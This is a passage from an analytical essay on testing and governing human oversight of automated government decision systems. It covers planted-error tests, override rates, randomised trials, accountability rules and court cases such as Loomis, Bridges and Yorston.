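Having a third person settle disagreements between an official and the software takes less work than rereading every file. If they disagree in 15% of cases, the third person reads 150 files in every 1,000. But this misses cases in which the official and the software made the same mistake, so the third person should also read a few randomly chosen files on which they agreed.

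Officials also need to know that they can safely disagree with the system. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made, and a trainer warned them not to correct people's profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Staff rarely corrected them. Albright's study of bail judges also suggests that concern about blame affects decisions. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which fits the idea that judges have less to fear from a mistake when they follow a recommendation.

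Monitoring can also have the opposite effect. In the workplace experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI advice when a personnel evaluator could see how much they relied on it. The researchers could reproduce the effect by overruling 14% of the recommendations that unobserved workers had accepted. These workers feared looking dependent on the AI, whereas the Polish staff seem to have feared looking disobedient. An agency that monitors its officials should therefore tell them what it is looking for, which can't be a particular number of overrides.

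Protecting officials who override the system makes them more likely to disagree with it, but does not make their disagreement more accurate. The agency has to test officials to find out whether they disagree in the right cases.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to test officials in the emergency-brake role is to plant files with known errors among the real ones and count how many they stop. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends this method, which it calls "mystery shopping". The agency running the test can copy its own past mistakes, and it has to intercept any planted file that officials miss before a letter goes out.

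Asking officials how well they are doing is no substitute for testing their reviews. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks, and some of its results contained defects that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defects, and sometimes misread evidence of them.

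An agency can plant an error in the incoming data to test whether the referral rules send the case to an official, or in the official's queue to test whether the official notices it. The agency also has to count how many correct files officials stop, since an official who stops every file will catch every planted error.

Suppose an official reviews 400 files a day, one of which contains a planted error, and catches 30 of the 50 planted errors over ten weeks. The official's true catch rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 75%. With 200 planted errors and the same share caught, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%, so it makes sense to pool results from several officials. Pooling also makes the test less threatening to each of them.

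The test will probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. If there are two real errors a day, planting one more raises the number by half, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of, so the random sample of automated decisions is still needed to find the others.

### How long it takes to stop

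To judge whether human review works as an emergency brake, the agency needs to know whether reviewers catch single errors and how long a faulty system would keep running after the first sign of trouble.

Suppose an update makes the software wrongly reject 30 applications a day. The first justified complaint arrives on day 4, someone recognises the pattern on day 18, a manager orders a stop on day 25 and the software stops on day 27. In the 23 days between that complaint and the stop, the software issues 690 wrong rejections. The agency takes 14 of those days to recognise the problem, seven to decide on a stop and two to carry it out. A better off switch would save at most two days, so this agency should first improve how it reads complaints.

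In Robodebt, most of the delay came after the warning signs were public. An agency can test for that weakness by reporting an invented but realistic fault and timing how long the report takes to reach someone who has the authority to stop the system. The drill should also cover what happens next, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to be able to switch quickly to a process run entirely by people. They also advise senior staff to investigate if officials suddenly overrule the software less often, which could be the first sign that something has changed.

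The share of referrals in which officials change the outcome is easier to count but harder to interpret. Suppose officials change 6 of 600 tax returns referred for unusually high expenses and 120 of 400 referred for foreign pensions. The low rate for the first group could mean that the referral rule wastes time, or that officials are approving those returns without checking them properly. If a colleague re-examines 100 of the unchanged returns in that group from scratch and finds ten wrong, the rule is selecting returns worth checking and officials are missing the errors. Changes can also be wrong, as the Dutch childcare benefits cases showed.

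### Blind second decisions

Planted errors work less well for testing assessors, because many of their cases have no agreed correct answer. An agency can instead give a sample of cases to a second official who sees neither the score nor the first official's decision.

The comparison needs a baseline, since officials also disagree without software. Suppose two officials disagree in 30 of 200 cases when neither sees the score, and in 50 of another 200 when only one does. The extra 20 disagreements suggest that the score is changing decisions, though in samples this small chance could readily produce a difference almost as large. Reading the files on which they disagreed will show whether the official with the score tends to be harsher, and towards whom.

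Blind second decisions can't show which official was right. If the dispute is over a question of judgement, such as whether cancelling someone's payment is appropriate, the best standard available may be a panel of experienced people discussing the disputed files. If the question has a factual answer, the agency can find out what happened.

### Why the override rate says little

How often an assessor overrides the software is the easiest part of their work to measure. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this a simple method that can serve as a starting point for further investigation, but it is little more than that.

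Suppose software chooses between two outcomes and is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. Two officials review the same 1,000 cases:

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 60 |
| Software's errors corrected, out of 150 | 40 | 45 |
| Software's correct results spoiled, out of 850 | 60 | 15 |
| Correct decisions at the end | 830 | 880 |

A overrides the software more often than B, but leaves 20 more people with a wrong decision than the software would have done alone. An official who approved everything unread would have done better than A, with 850 correct decisions. B corrects 45 errors and spoils only 15 good results. A manager who takes overrides as a sign of independent thought would therefore prefer the official who makes the decisions worse.

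The final number of correct decisions is 850 plus the right overrides minus the wrong ones, so overrides help only if more than half of them are right. A's overrides are right 40% of the time and B's 75%. The two officials find almost the same number of errors, but A overrides correct results more often, so telling A to be more critical would probably make things worse.

The 50% mark applies only if all mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly refusing a benefit does four times as much harm as wrongly granting it, overriding refusals does more good than harm when more than one in five overrides is right.

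Officials can differ widely in how well they override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The two groups overrode it at similar rates, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges did better.

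The better judges seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became stricter with unrelated defendants after hearing a case in which someone had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

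### Outcomes nobody sees

To fill in a table like the one for officials A and B, the agency must know the right answer in every case, but it usually knows only some of the answers. A court learns whether someone reoffends after release only if it releases them, and a benefit office learns whether a claim was wrong only if it investigates. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose an official receives 1,000 flagged claims, investigates 300 and finds 90 overpayments, a rate of 30%. The official closes the other 700 without an investigation, so the agency's records don't show how many of those contained an overpayment. The official chose very well if 35 of them did (5%), but no better than chance if 210 did (30%).

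A benefit office can tell the two situations apart by investigating 100 closed claims chosen at random. It would expect to find about 5 overpayments in the first situation and about 30 in the second.

Courts can't release a random sample of people whom a judge considers dangerous, so Angelova and colleagues made use of differences between judges. The city assigned cases roughly at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose judges who release 70% of defendants see 12% of them miss court or reoffend, those who release 80% see 14%, and those who release 90% see 16%. If the trend continues, the figure for releasing everyone would be 18%. From estimates like this, the researchers worked out how defendants would have behaved if the algorithm had decided. The method requires many decision-makers with comparable cases, and an assumption about how the trend continues. Several ways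 of extending the trend gave similar results.

They also compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because otherwise a strict judge would look skilled just for releasing few people.

### The official, the software and both together

To learn whether the arrangement is worthwhile, an agency has to compare it with the official alone and the software alone. Under the most demanding standard for oversight that Gaube and colleagues name, people and software together must do better than either would separately. Official B meets this standard if B would have got fewer than 880 cases right without the software.

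*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make the comparison by randomly withholding the software's recommendation in some cases, as in the Colorado trial. The official still makes every decision, so the test is possible even where the law forbids full automation. The person concerned must not know whether the official saw the recommendation, because knowing might change that person's behaviour.

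Randomisation also gets around the missing outcomes. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, a judge without the recommendation releases 700, of whom 100 reoffend and 600 don't. Out of another 1,000, the judge sees the recommendation and releases 720, of whom 90 reoffend and 630 don't. Nobody knows how many of the detained people were harmless. But because chance decided who went into which group, each group contains about the same number of harmless people. Call it *H*. The judge has then wrongly detained *H* − 600 people in the first group and *H* − 630 in the second. Adding the people wrongly released gives:

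- without the recommendation: 100 + *H* − 600 = *H* − 500 mistakes
- with it: 90 + *H* − 630 = *H* − 540 mistakes

The recommendation prevented about 40 mistakes per 1,000 people, whatever the value of *H*. The court therefore knows which arrangement leads to fewer mistakes, although it still can't tell how many it makes in total.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to the single-judge trial by Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decided 943 cases without seeing the tool's recommendation and 948 after seeing it. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the decisions were no more accurate. An agency that measured only agreement would have known that the judge was using the tool, but not that the tool wasn't improving the decisions.

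Results for the software alone are less exact, because the judge made the decision in every case. Among the 943 cases, the judge released 195 people from whom the software would have required cash bail, so the researchers could see how they behaved. The software would have released another 89 people without cash bail, but the judge did not, so their outcomes are unknown. The researchers therefore calculated a range of possible results. It was narrow enough to show that the software alone would have been worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent offences, mainly because it would have required cash bail from people who would have done neither.

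A benefit office can run the same kind of trial, but it needs to establish the right answer in about 2,000 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 85% to 88%. An office with fewer cases could run a joint trial with other offices that use the same software.

### Acting on the results

Before testing the human review, an agency should decide which results would lead it to make changes, because afterwards it will have reasons to explain away a bad result. What it should change depends on why the review fell short.

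Officials need more support if they catch more errors under better conditions. If they catch 60% of planted errors normally and 90% when the payslip appears beside the income figure, the agency should change the screen. If they catch 90% only with ten minutes per file, the agency has to pay for that time or accept that they will miss more errors. Official A may need feedback, since someone who never learns which overrides were wrong can't improve.

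If support doesn't help, the agency should consider changing the official's role. For example, if A's overrides are right whenever a record is missing but mostly wrong otherwise, A could keep the power to override in the first kind of case and need a second reader in the rest. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled decision-makers and, where that fails, constraining the least skilled. If officials add more errors than they remove in a bound decision, the agency could give them the emergency brake instead of asking them to decide each case, if the law allows it. Conversely, if officials with an emergency brake miss most errors in one group of cases, such as people with foreign pensions, an official should decide those cases from the start.

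When officials decide just as well without the score, as in Dane County, the agency has little reason to keep paying for it. If they decide better without it, the agency should withdraw it. The agency should also withdraw software whose mistakes officials can't recognise even with time, training and the original documents, unless tests show that the software is reliable enough without their review. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability, and that a badly designed review can create an illusion of control.

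An agency can withdraw a system only if someone can take over the work. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to be extremely cautious about adopting AI if they lack the staff to oversee it in the long run, which includes being able to take it out of service. An agency that plans to pay for its software by cutting the staff who decide cases by hand should first work out who would decide those cases if the software failed its tests.

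## Who answers for the decision

Some wrong decisions will reach people however well an agency tests its reviewers, and somebody will then have to explain them to a court, an ombudsman or a parliament. Accountability in Bovens's sense depends on who can explain a decision, who can question the explanation, what records both sides will need, and who bears the consequences if the explanation fails. An agency can settle these questions beforehand.

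Software can't answer for a decision because it has nothing to lose. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that accountability works on officials because they respond to penalties, such as losing a promotion or a job. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between software and staff. They argue that such sinks result from design decisions and that AI can be used without creating them.

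| | Emergency-brake role | Assessor role |
|---|---|---|
| Who can explain the decision | The people who wrote the rule and run the system | The official, for how they weighed the evidence; the developers, for the risk profile |
| Who can question them | Courts in single cases; auditors, ombudsmen and parliaments about the rule | Courts in single cases; auditors about the profile and the pattern of decisions |
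| Records they need | Rule version, input data, test results, and every order to stop or restart | The same for the profile, plus what the official saw and why they agreed or disagreed |
| Who should bear the consequences | The agency and its senior managers; an official only for ignoring a warning they could have acted on | The agency; an official only for carelessness in matters they really controlled |
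| The usual excuse | "The computer decided" | "The official decided" |

Someone also has to answer for the claim that the system works. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, recommends recording who justifies that claim, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It notes that a public body may be both the provider and the user of a system. Such a body needs an outside auditor so that it isn't the only one scrutinising its own system.

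### When the software decides

Suppose a programmer misreads a legal term and the software wrongly rejects 3,000 applications. The official with the power to stop the system opened 40 files that week, none of them affected, so they couldn't have prevented the rejections and can't explain them. The people who interpreted the term, approved the code and set the referral rules could have prevented all 3,000. The official deserves blame only if they received a warning and had the time and authority to act on it.

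Legal systems generally hold the authority responsible for an automated decision. Ferrari Zumbini adds that the authority answers for choosing, designing, configuring and managing the system. Spain's Law 40/2015 defines an automated act as one carried out in an administrative procedure without a civil servant's direct involvement, and treats it as the authority's own act. Article 41 also requires the authority to name in advance the bodies in charge of specifying, programming, maintaining and supervising the system, and the body that answers for it on appeal. This is more useful than a rule that only attributes the act to the authority, because it establishes who has to repair the code as well as whom a citizen can sue.

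Austria's general procedure law requires an authorised person to approve and sign each written decision, including one generated by software. Federal tax law instead treats a decision as approved because it came from the authority's own IT system. Ferrari Zumbini concedes that the signature may be a formality. The tax rule therefore reflects more accurately how mass decisions are made, because it doesn't imply that an official has read each assessment.

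An agency may also try to argue that nobody made a decision. In *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), a New Zealand Court of Appeal case, a man challenged errors in a report of his convictions produced by Ministry of Justice software. Once a court passed sentence, the software replaced the date of conviction with the date of sentence. The High Court had held that it couldn't review the production of such reports, which it called "essentially mechanical".

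The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in February 2026 because the ministry had by then corrected the report. *Automation under review*, a summary by the law firm Simpson Grierson, says the court nevertheless disagreed with the High Court's reasoning. In its view, the ministry controlled the system and was responsible for its accuracy, and producing the reports was an exercise of executive power that courts must be able to review. The Supreme Court later refused permission for a further appeal, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Supreme Court sees no live issue in proceeding about criminal record accuracy*. Because the Court of Appeal didn't need to settle the point, a later court could still decide otherwise.

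### When an official's name is on the letter

Responsibility may be unclear even in the assessor role, where an official makes the decision. In 2019 the researcher M.C. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, add that the operator also shields the people who designed, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better placed to prevent the harm.

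Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched his face. The three companies behind the system blamed the people operating it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an investigator who receives 25 matches has to reject 24 of them. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

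Crootof and colleagues suggest that it is fair to hold the official responsible only if the official has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The hotline workers in Allegheny County largely met these conditions. The Dutch officials who received childcare benefit applications lacked the information, because they were not told why the applications had scored so high. An official with 67 seconds per file lacks the time.

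Under Italy's Law 132/2025, the person who decides "remains solely responsible". This rule does less well on the test, although Ferrari Zumbini considers it an extremely important guarantee that a human will always answer for measures involving AI. The law can give officials the power to reject a score, but they depend on developers for information and on managers and budgets for time. If "solely" means that no one else is responsible, the law creates a moral crumple zone.

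On a milder reading, "solely" excludes only the software from responsibility, so nobody can answer a complaint by saying that the computer decided. Italy's constitution supports this reading, since it extends officials' civil liability to the state and public bodies they work for. The rule would then be useful, though it would not define what the developers and managers are responsible for. Until a court settles the meaning, Italian officials have good reason to keep a record of what the system showed them and what it left out.

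The harsher reading would also upset the "public service bargain", a term Schmitz and Bryson take from Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge. Officials accept limits on their discretion, and in exchange they carry little personal blame for decisions that comply with the rules. An official who must use a score they can't check, and who alone answers for the result, loses that protection while their discretion stays limited.

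Involving the official more closely doesn't necessarily make responsibility clearer. Chiodo and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and attributing it. If the official only approves or rejects a finished result, the official's contribution is easy to see, but how the software reached the result is not. If the software consults the official ten times along the way, the answers help to explain the outcome, but it is hard to tell which answer, or which calculation between two answers, caused a mistake. The trade-off matters most to an agency that wants to discipline someone. A citizen doesn't need to know what caused the mistake as long as the whole authority answers for the decision.

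### What the human is there to do

Lawmakers often require a human to be involved without saying what that person should achieve. In one version of this, they overlook the problems that come from combining people and machines, and assume that adding a person to a system adds human strengths and removes the machine's weaknesses. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

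Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles a human may have in an automated system. One is to correct the system by fixing errors, allowing for unusual circumstances or countering bias. Another is to take over when the system fails. Others are to give reasons, respect the dignity of the person concerned, carry legal or moral responsibility, or simply show that somebody has done something about the risks. The remaining roles are to slow the system down on purpose, preserve employment, and help people use the system.

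An official who can stop an automated system mainly corrects errors and takes over after a failure. An official who assesses risk profiles also considers individual circumstances and gives reasons. These roles need different tests. Planted errors can show whether an official corrects mistakes, but they are a poor test of whether a claimant had a fair hearing.

Some of the nine jobs can also conflict. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people found legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. An official could therefore make a decision look more legitimate without improving it. Before an agency makes an official responsible for a decision, it should check that the official can do at least one of the other jobs well enough to answer for that work.

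*Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, a 2026 paper by Jake Goldenfein, starts from the organisation that employs the human. It distinguishes laws that treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as a "supply chain input". The assessor resembles the final decision-maker, and the official with an emergency brake resembles the system operator. The specialists who checked the Home Office's interview summaries before asylum officials saw them may be supply chain inputs, since they improved the material for someone else's decision.

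In Goldenfein's account, organisations use these legal forms to manage efficiency, control and liability. An agency could, for example, call its staff final decision-makers to satisfy the law but give them an operator's screen and workload. Comparing the legal form with the actual job would expose the mismatch.

Goldenfein also criticises researchers who combine regulation with human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, for treating all automation as largely alike. Crootof and colleagues draw on that field, but the criticism only partly fits them because they insist that the right rules depend on the setting. Goldenfein also claims that studies consistently find no improvement in performance from human oversight. That claim is too strong, given that child injuries fell in the Colorado trial.

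### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Of the others, some rely on officials' freedom to override the software, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that most evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies depend on, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools seem acceptable. Agency leaders and vendors can take credit for an algorithm when it works and blame its users when it doesn't.

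Green cites the example of the Austrian Public Employment Service, which praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for assessing job seekers. When the public objected, the agency described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that a person would review. *Humanwashing* (2026) applies Green's criticism to AI developers, who often respond to concerns about their systems by promising a human in the loop. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) similarly warns that an official who can't genuinely contest the output provides "the form of accountability without its substance".

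Green also argues that better oversight would not solve every problem. If an official corrected every wrong match in a police surveillance system, the system would be more accurate, but people might still object to the surveillance. The corrections would even make it harder to argue that the police should not use the system at all.

Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. It considers whether the use is unacceptable in principle, how much discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the algorithm is relative to the stakes. Green would let trustworthy software make most low-discretion decisions, and would leave high-discretion decisions entirely to people if the software is untrustworthy. In the other two cases,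 people should decide by default, and the agency should add an algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

If the agency plans to have people work with the algorithm, it must also show that they can do so. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the practitioners who would use the tool, followed by monitoring once the tool is in use.

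At the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether to approve the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. A city department publishes a report on the proposed uses and effects, the council discusses it at a public meeting, and the department may go ahead only if the council agrees. A rule like this would have brought Amsterdam's Smart Check before the city council years earlier.

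*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that agencies can design reviews that force officials to use their judgement, and suggests looking for officials who never override the system or seem to do so at random, and requiring written reasons for the highest-stakes decisions. However, override rates are weak evidence of whether officials are using their judgement, and planted errors or blind second decisions would show more. Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that oversight can become symbolic and turn overseers into scapegoats. They propose defining roles clearly and evaluating how well oversight works, though they admit that legal requirements are hard to turn into tests.

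These replies deal better with Green's doubts about people's abilities than with his point about blame. An agency could have excellent reviewers and still make them answer for a tool that its leaders should never have bought. Having a named senior official sign the justification would help, because someone above the reviewers would then be open to questioning.

Green's proposal has weaknesses too. Elected politicians can approve bad systems, as the Australian government did when it adopted Robodebt in a budget. A full public procedure for every minor tool would also take time an agency could spend on testing, which is presumably why Green would require it only above a certain level of risk. His proposal is most convincing for systems that can take away someone's income, liberty or children.

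### How courts have treated the human's part

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied heavily on the judge's freedom to disagree with a risk score. Eric Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision in a case involving a drive-by shooting. The sentencing judge had referred to scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine the tool's secret formula and that the sentencing court had denied him an individualized sentence.

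The Supreme Court allowed judges to use the scores as long as they didn't determine the sentence and came with a written warning about the tool's limitations. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. Green finds this reasoning contradictory because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to look at scores that may not change any. The warning doesn't resolve the contradiction, because judges learn from it that the tool may be unreliable but not when to disregard it.

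South Wales Police used live facial recognition in public places in Cardiff without ever taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found that this breached their equality duty. Officers checked each match before acting on it, and the lower court had considered this an important safeguard. The Court of Appeal found that these checks did not make up for the failure to investigate bias, partly because people also make mistakes when identifying faces.

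An officer who checks matches one at a time can't tell whether the software produces more false matches for one group than another. Whoever introduces the system has to find that out, so *Bridges* puts responsibility close to where Green wants it. The court also found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court considered the employment service's algorithm in September 2025 and found that it didn't make prohibited automated decisions because advisers had full authority to decide, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The algorithm sorts job seekers into groups with high, medium or low prospects, which affects the help they can get. People in the lowest group can't get some expensive specialised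 training.

The court examined the advisers' role, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*. Advisers had to interview the job seeker first and consider facts the algorithm didn't use, such as debts, housing and motivation. They could see an explanation of the classification and ask a colleague to check it. The software couldn't overwrite their corrections. Managers monitored how often advisers made changes, so they could intervene if someone routinely accepted the result. The court therefore distinguished the system from SCHUFA's credit scores.

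These safeguards are sensible, and the ruling helps show what a court may look for. But the service had suspended the system at the start of 2021, after a voluntary pilot, and had never made it compulsory. The court found no signs that advisers would treat the score as decisive, and relied on the advisers' instructions and the controls around them. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt such recommendations. If the service reintroduces the system and advisers with heavy caseloads stop correcting it, the facts behind the ruling will have changed.

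### What the reasons must say

People can question an algorithm's part in a decision only if they know about it. French public bodies must tell people when they have used an algorithm to make an individual decision, and must explain its rules on request. When software alone makes the decision, France's data protection law also requires the body to understand the system well enough to explain in detail how the system treated the person concerned. Since July 2020, such a decision has been void if it doesn't disclose the automated processing. This sanction doesn't cover decisions that an official makes with an algorithm's help, so an agency could avoid it by adding an official who contributes little to the decision.

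Disclosing the algorithm is not the same as giving reasons. Ferrari Zumbini compared how different countries would treat a business licence refusal that cites only the "negative opinion" of an AI program, and found that nearly all would consider it unlawful. Dutch law requires the authority to explain what part the algorithm played, which choices it made about the input data, and how these led to the outcome.

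If an official follows a score, the statement of reasons should give the facts and the legal rule, explain what the score estimates and how it affected the decision, and answer the person's main argument. "The system classified your application as high risk" does none of this. A better letter would explain that software selected the application for a check, that the tax register shows €640 in wages for March, and that the payslip contradicts the applicant's claim that this was a refund of expenses.

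That second letter would still justify the decision if the official deleted the sentence about the software. Imagining that deletion is a good test when the score only prompted a check, but it doesn't work when the law lets the official rely on the prediction itself, as with a child's risk of harm. The official then has to explain in the letter what the score means, for example that 14 in 100 children with similar records later entered foster care, and what else they knew about this child.

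If the official departs from the score, they should state in their reasons what outweighed it. The data may have been wrong, the official may have known a fact that the software didn't take into account, or the law may require the official to consider something that the score doesn't measure. If the data were wrong, the official also needs to report the error so that someone can correct it for other decisions. A departure that harms the person needs especially careful reasons, because the person can point to a favourable score. A departure that helps the person may never reach a court, but an auditor will need the reasons to check whether officials are equally lenient to everyone.

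Officials should write these reasons when they decide. *Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (2026), a hypothetical case from the same comparative project, explains that an authority may present new arguments on appeal but can't later supply reasons it owed when it issued the decision. English law more readily allows later clarification. But a late explanation may be a rationalisation, and a language model can now write a plausible one for almost any outcome. A log of what officials opened, and when, is better evidence that they examined the case than a well-written explanation.

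The log of an automated decision must let someone repeat the calculation. If the system applies fixed rules, the log must contain the input data and the version of the rules. With a predictive model, the agency also has to keep the model itself, because retraining it may change the score. Estonia's X-Road, which connects the country's public databases, records every exchange of data between them. The United Kingdom has no law that specifically requires logs of automated decisions, though an authority without them will struggle to defend a decision in court.

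### Appeals, reopened cases and compensation

A person who appeals usually has to challenge the decision, and the software matters only as the cause of the mistake. Zußner (2026), in *An Irrational Recruitment System*, explains that someone in Austria who challenges an algorithmic decision must tell the administrative court which of their rights the decision infringed and why it was unlawful. In Estonia, too, people can challenge a decision in court whether or not software made it, according to Nyman-Metcalf (2026) in *Denial of a Bonus*.

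The emergency-brake role makes an appeal easier to win, because a bound decision has a correct answer that the person affected can prove from the law and the facts. But an official may never have looked at the case, so the person has to notice the error first. Under the assessor role, the person can put their case to an official before the decision and ask that official for reasons afterwards. But the decision is harder to prove wrong, because courts generally leave officials some room for judgement and the person may not know how much the score influenced the result.

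A successful appeal may help only the person who brings it. *An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program* (Zußner, 2026) describes a hypothetical Mrs Lupin, who points out that her income and tax were the same in two successive years, which would mean that the software had made a mistake. A court could annul her assessment, but other taxpayers with wrong assessments would keep them unless the authority looked for those cases. In the New Zealand case, the ministry removed the column of conviction dates from Mr Yorston's report and promised him tailor-made reports in future. When the High Court gave judgment, the ministry was still considering what to do about the software, which could presumably make the same mistake for anyone sentenced after the day of their conviction.

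Reopening every affected case is much easier in the emergency-brake role, because the agency can repair the rule and rerun the cases, as a German tax office could. Officials then need to review only cases with missing data or manual corrections. The agency also needs the legal power to change decisions whose appeal deadlines have passed. Mass correction is possible, as Michigan showed when it reversed about 44,000 fraud cases after MiDAS.

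When an official acts as assessor, the agency can recalculate a faulty score but not the official's judgement. Suppose a fault raised the scores of 3,000 applicants and officials refused 900 of them. The agency estimates from earlier refusal rates that officials would have refused 600 with correct scores. The fault therefore caused about 300 refusals, but nobody can tell which ones. Officials have to decide all 900 cases again, preferably without seeing the old score or decision. At 45 minutes per case, that takes 675 hours, or about four and a half months of one official's time.

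Compensation raises the same difficulty. When software has miscalculated a bound payment, the agency can work out exactly how much it owes, though it will still need individual claims for losses that don't appear in its records, such as eviction or loan interest. For each of the 900 refused applicants, the chance that the fault caused the refusal is one in three. A court that asks whether the fault more likely than not caused the loss would compensate none of them, even though the fault harmed about 300.

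Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament soon replaced that rule with full liability for mesothelioma, the cancer in those cases. A proportional rule would pay each refused applicant a third of the benefit. That is better than paying nobody, but it would give too little to the 300 whom the fault harmed and something to 600 who lost nothing. If the agency first decided the cases again, it could pay the full amount to those who should have received the benefit, and then make proportional payments to people whose files no longer contain enough evidence for a new decision.
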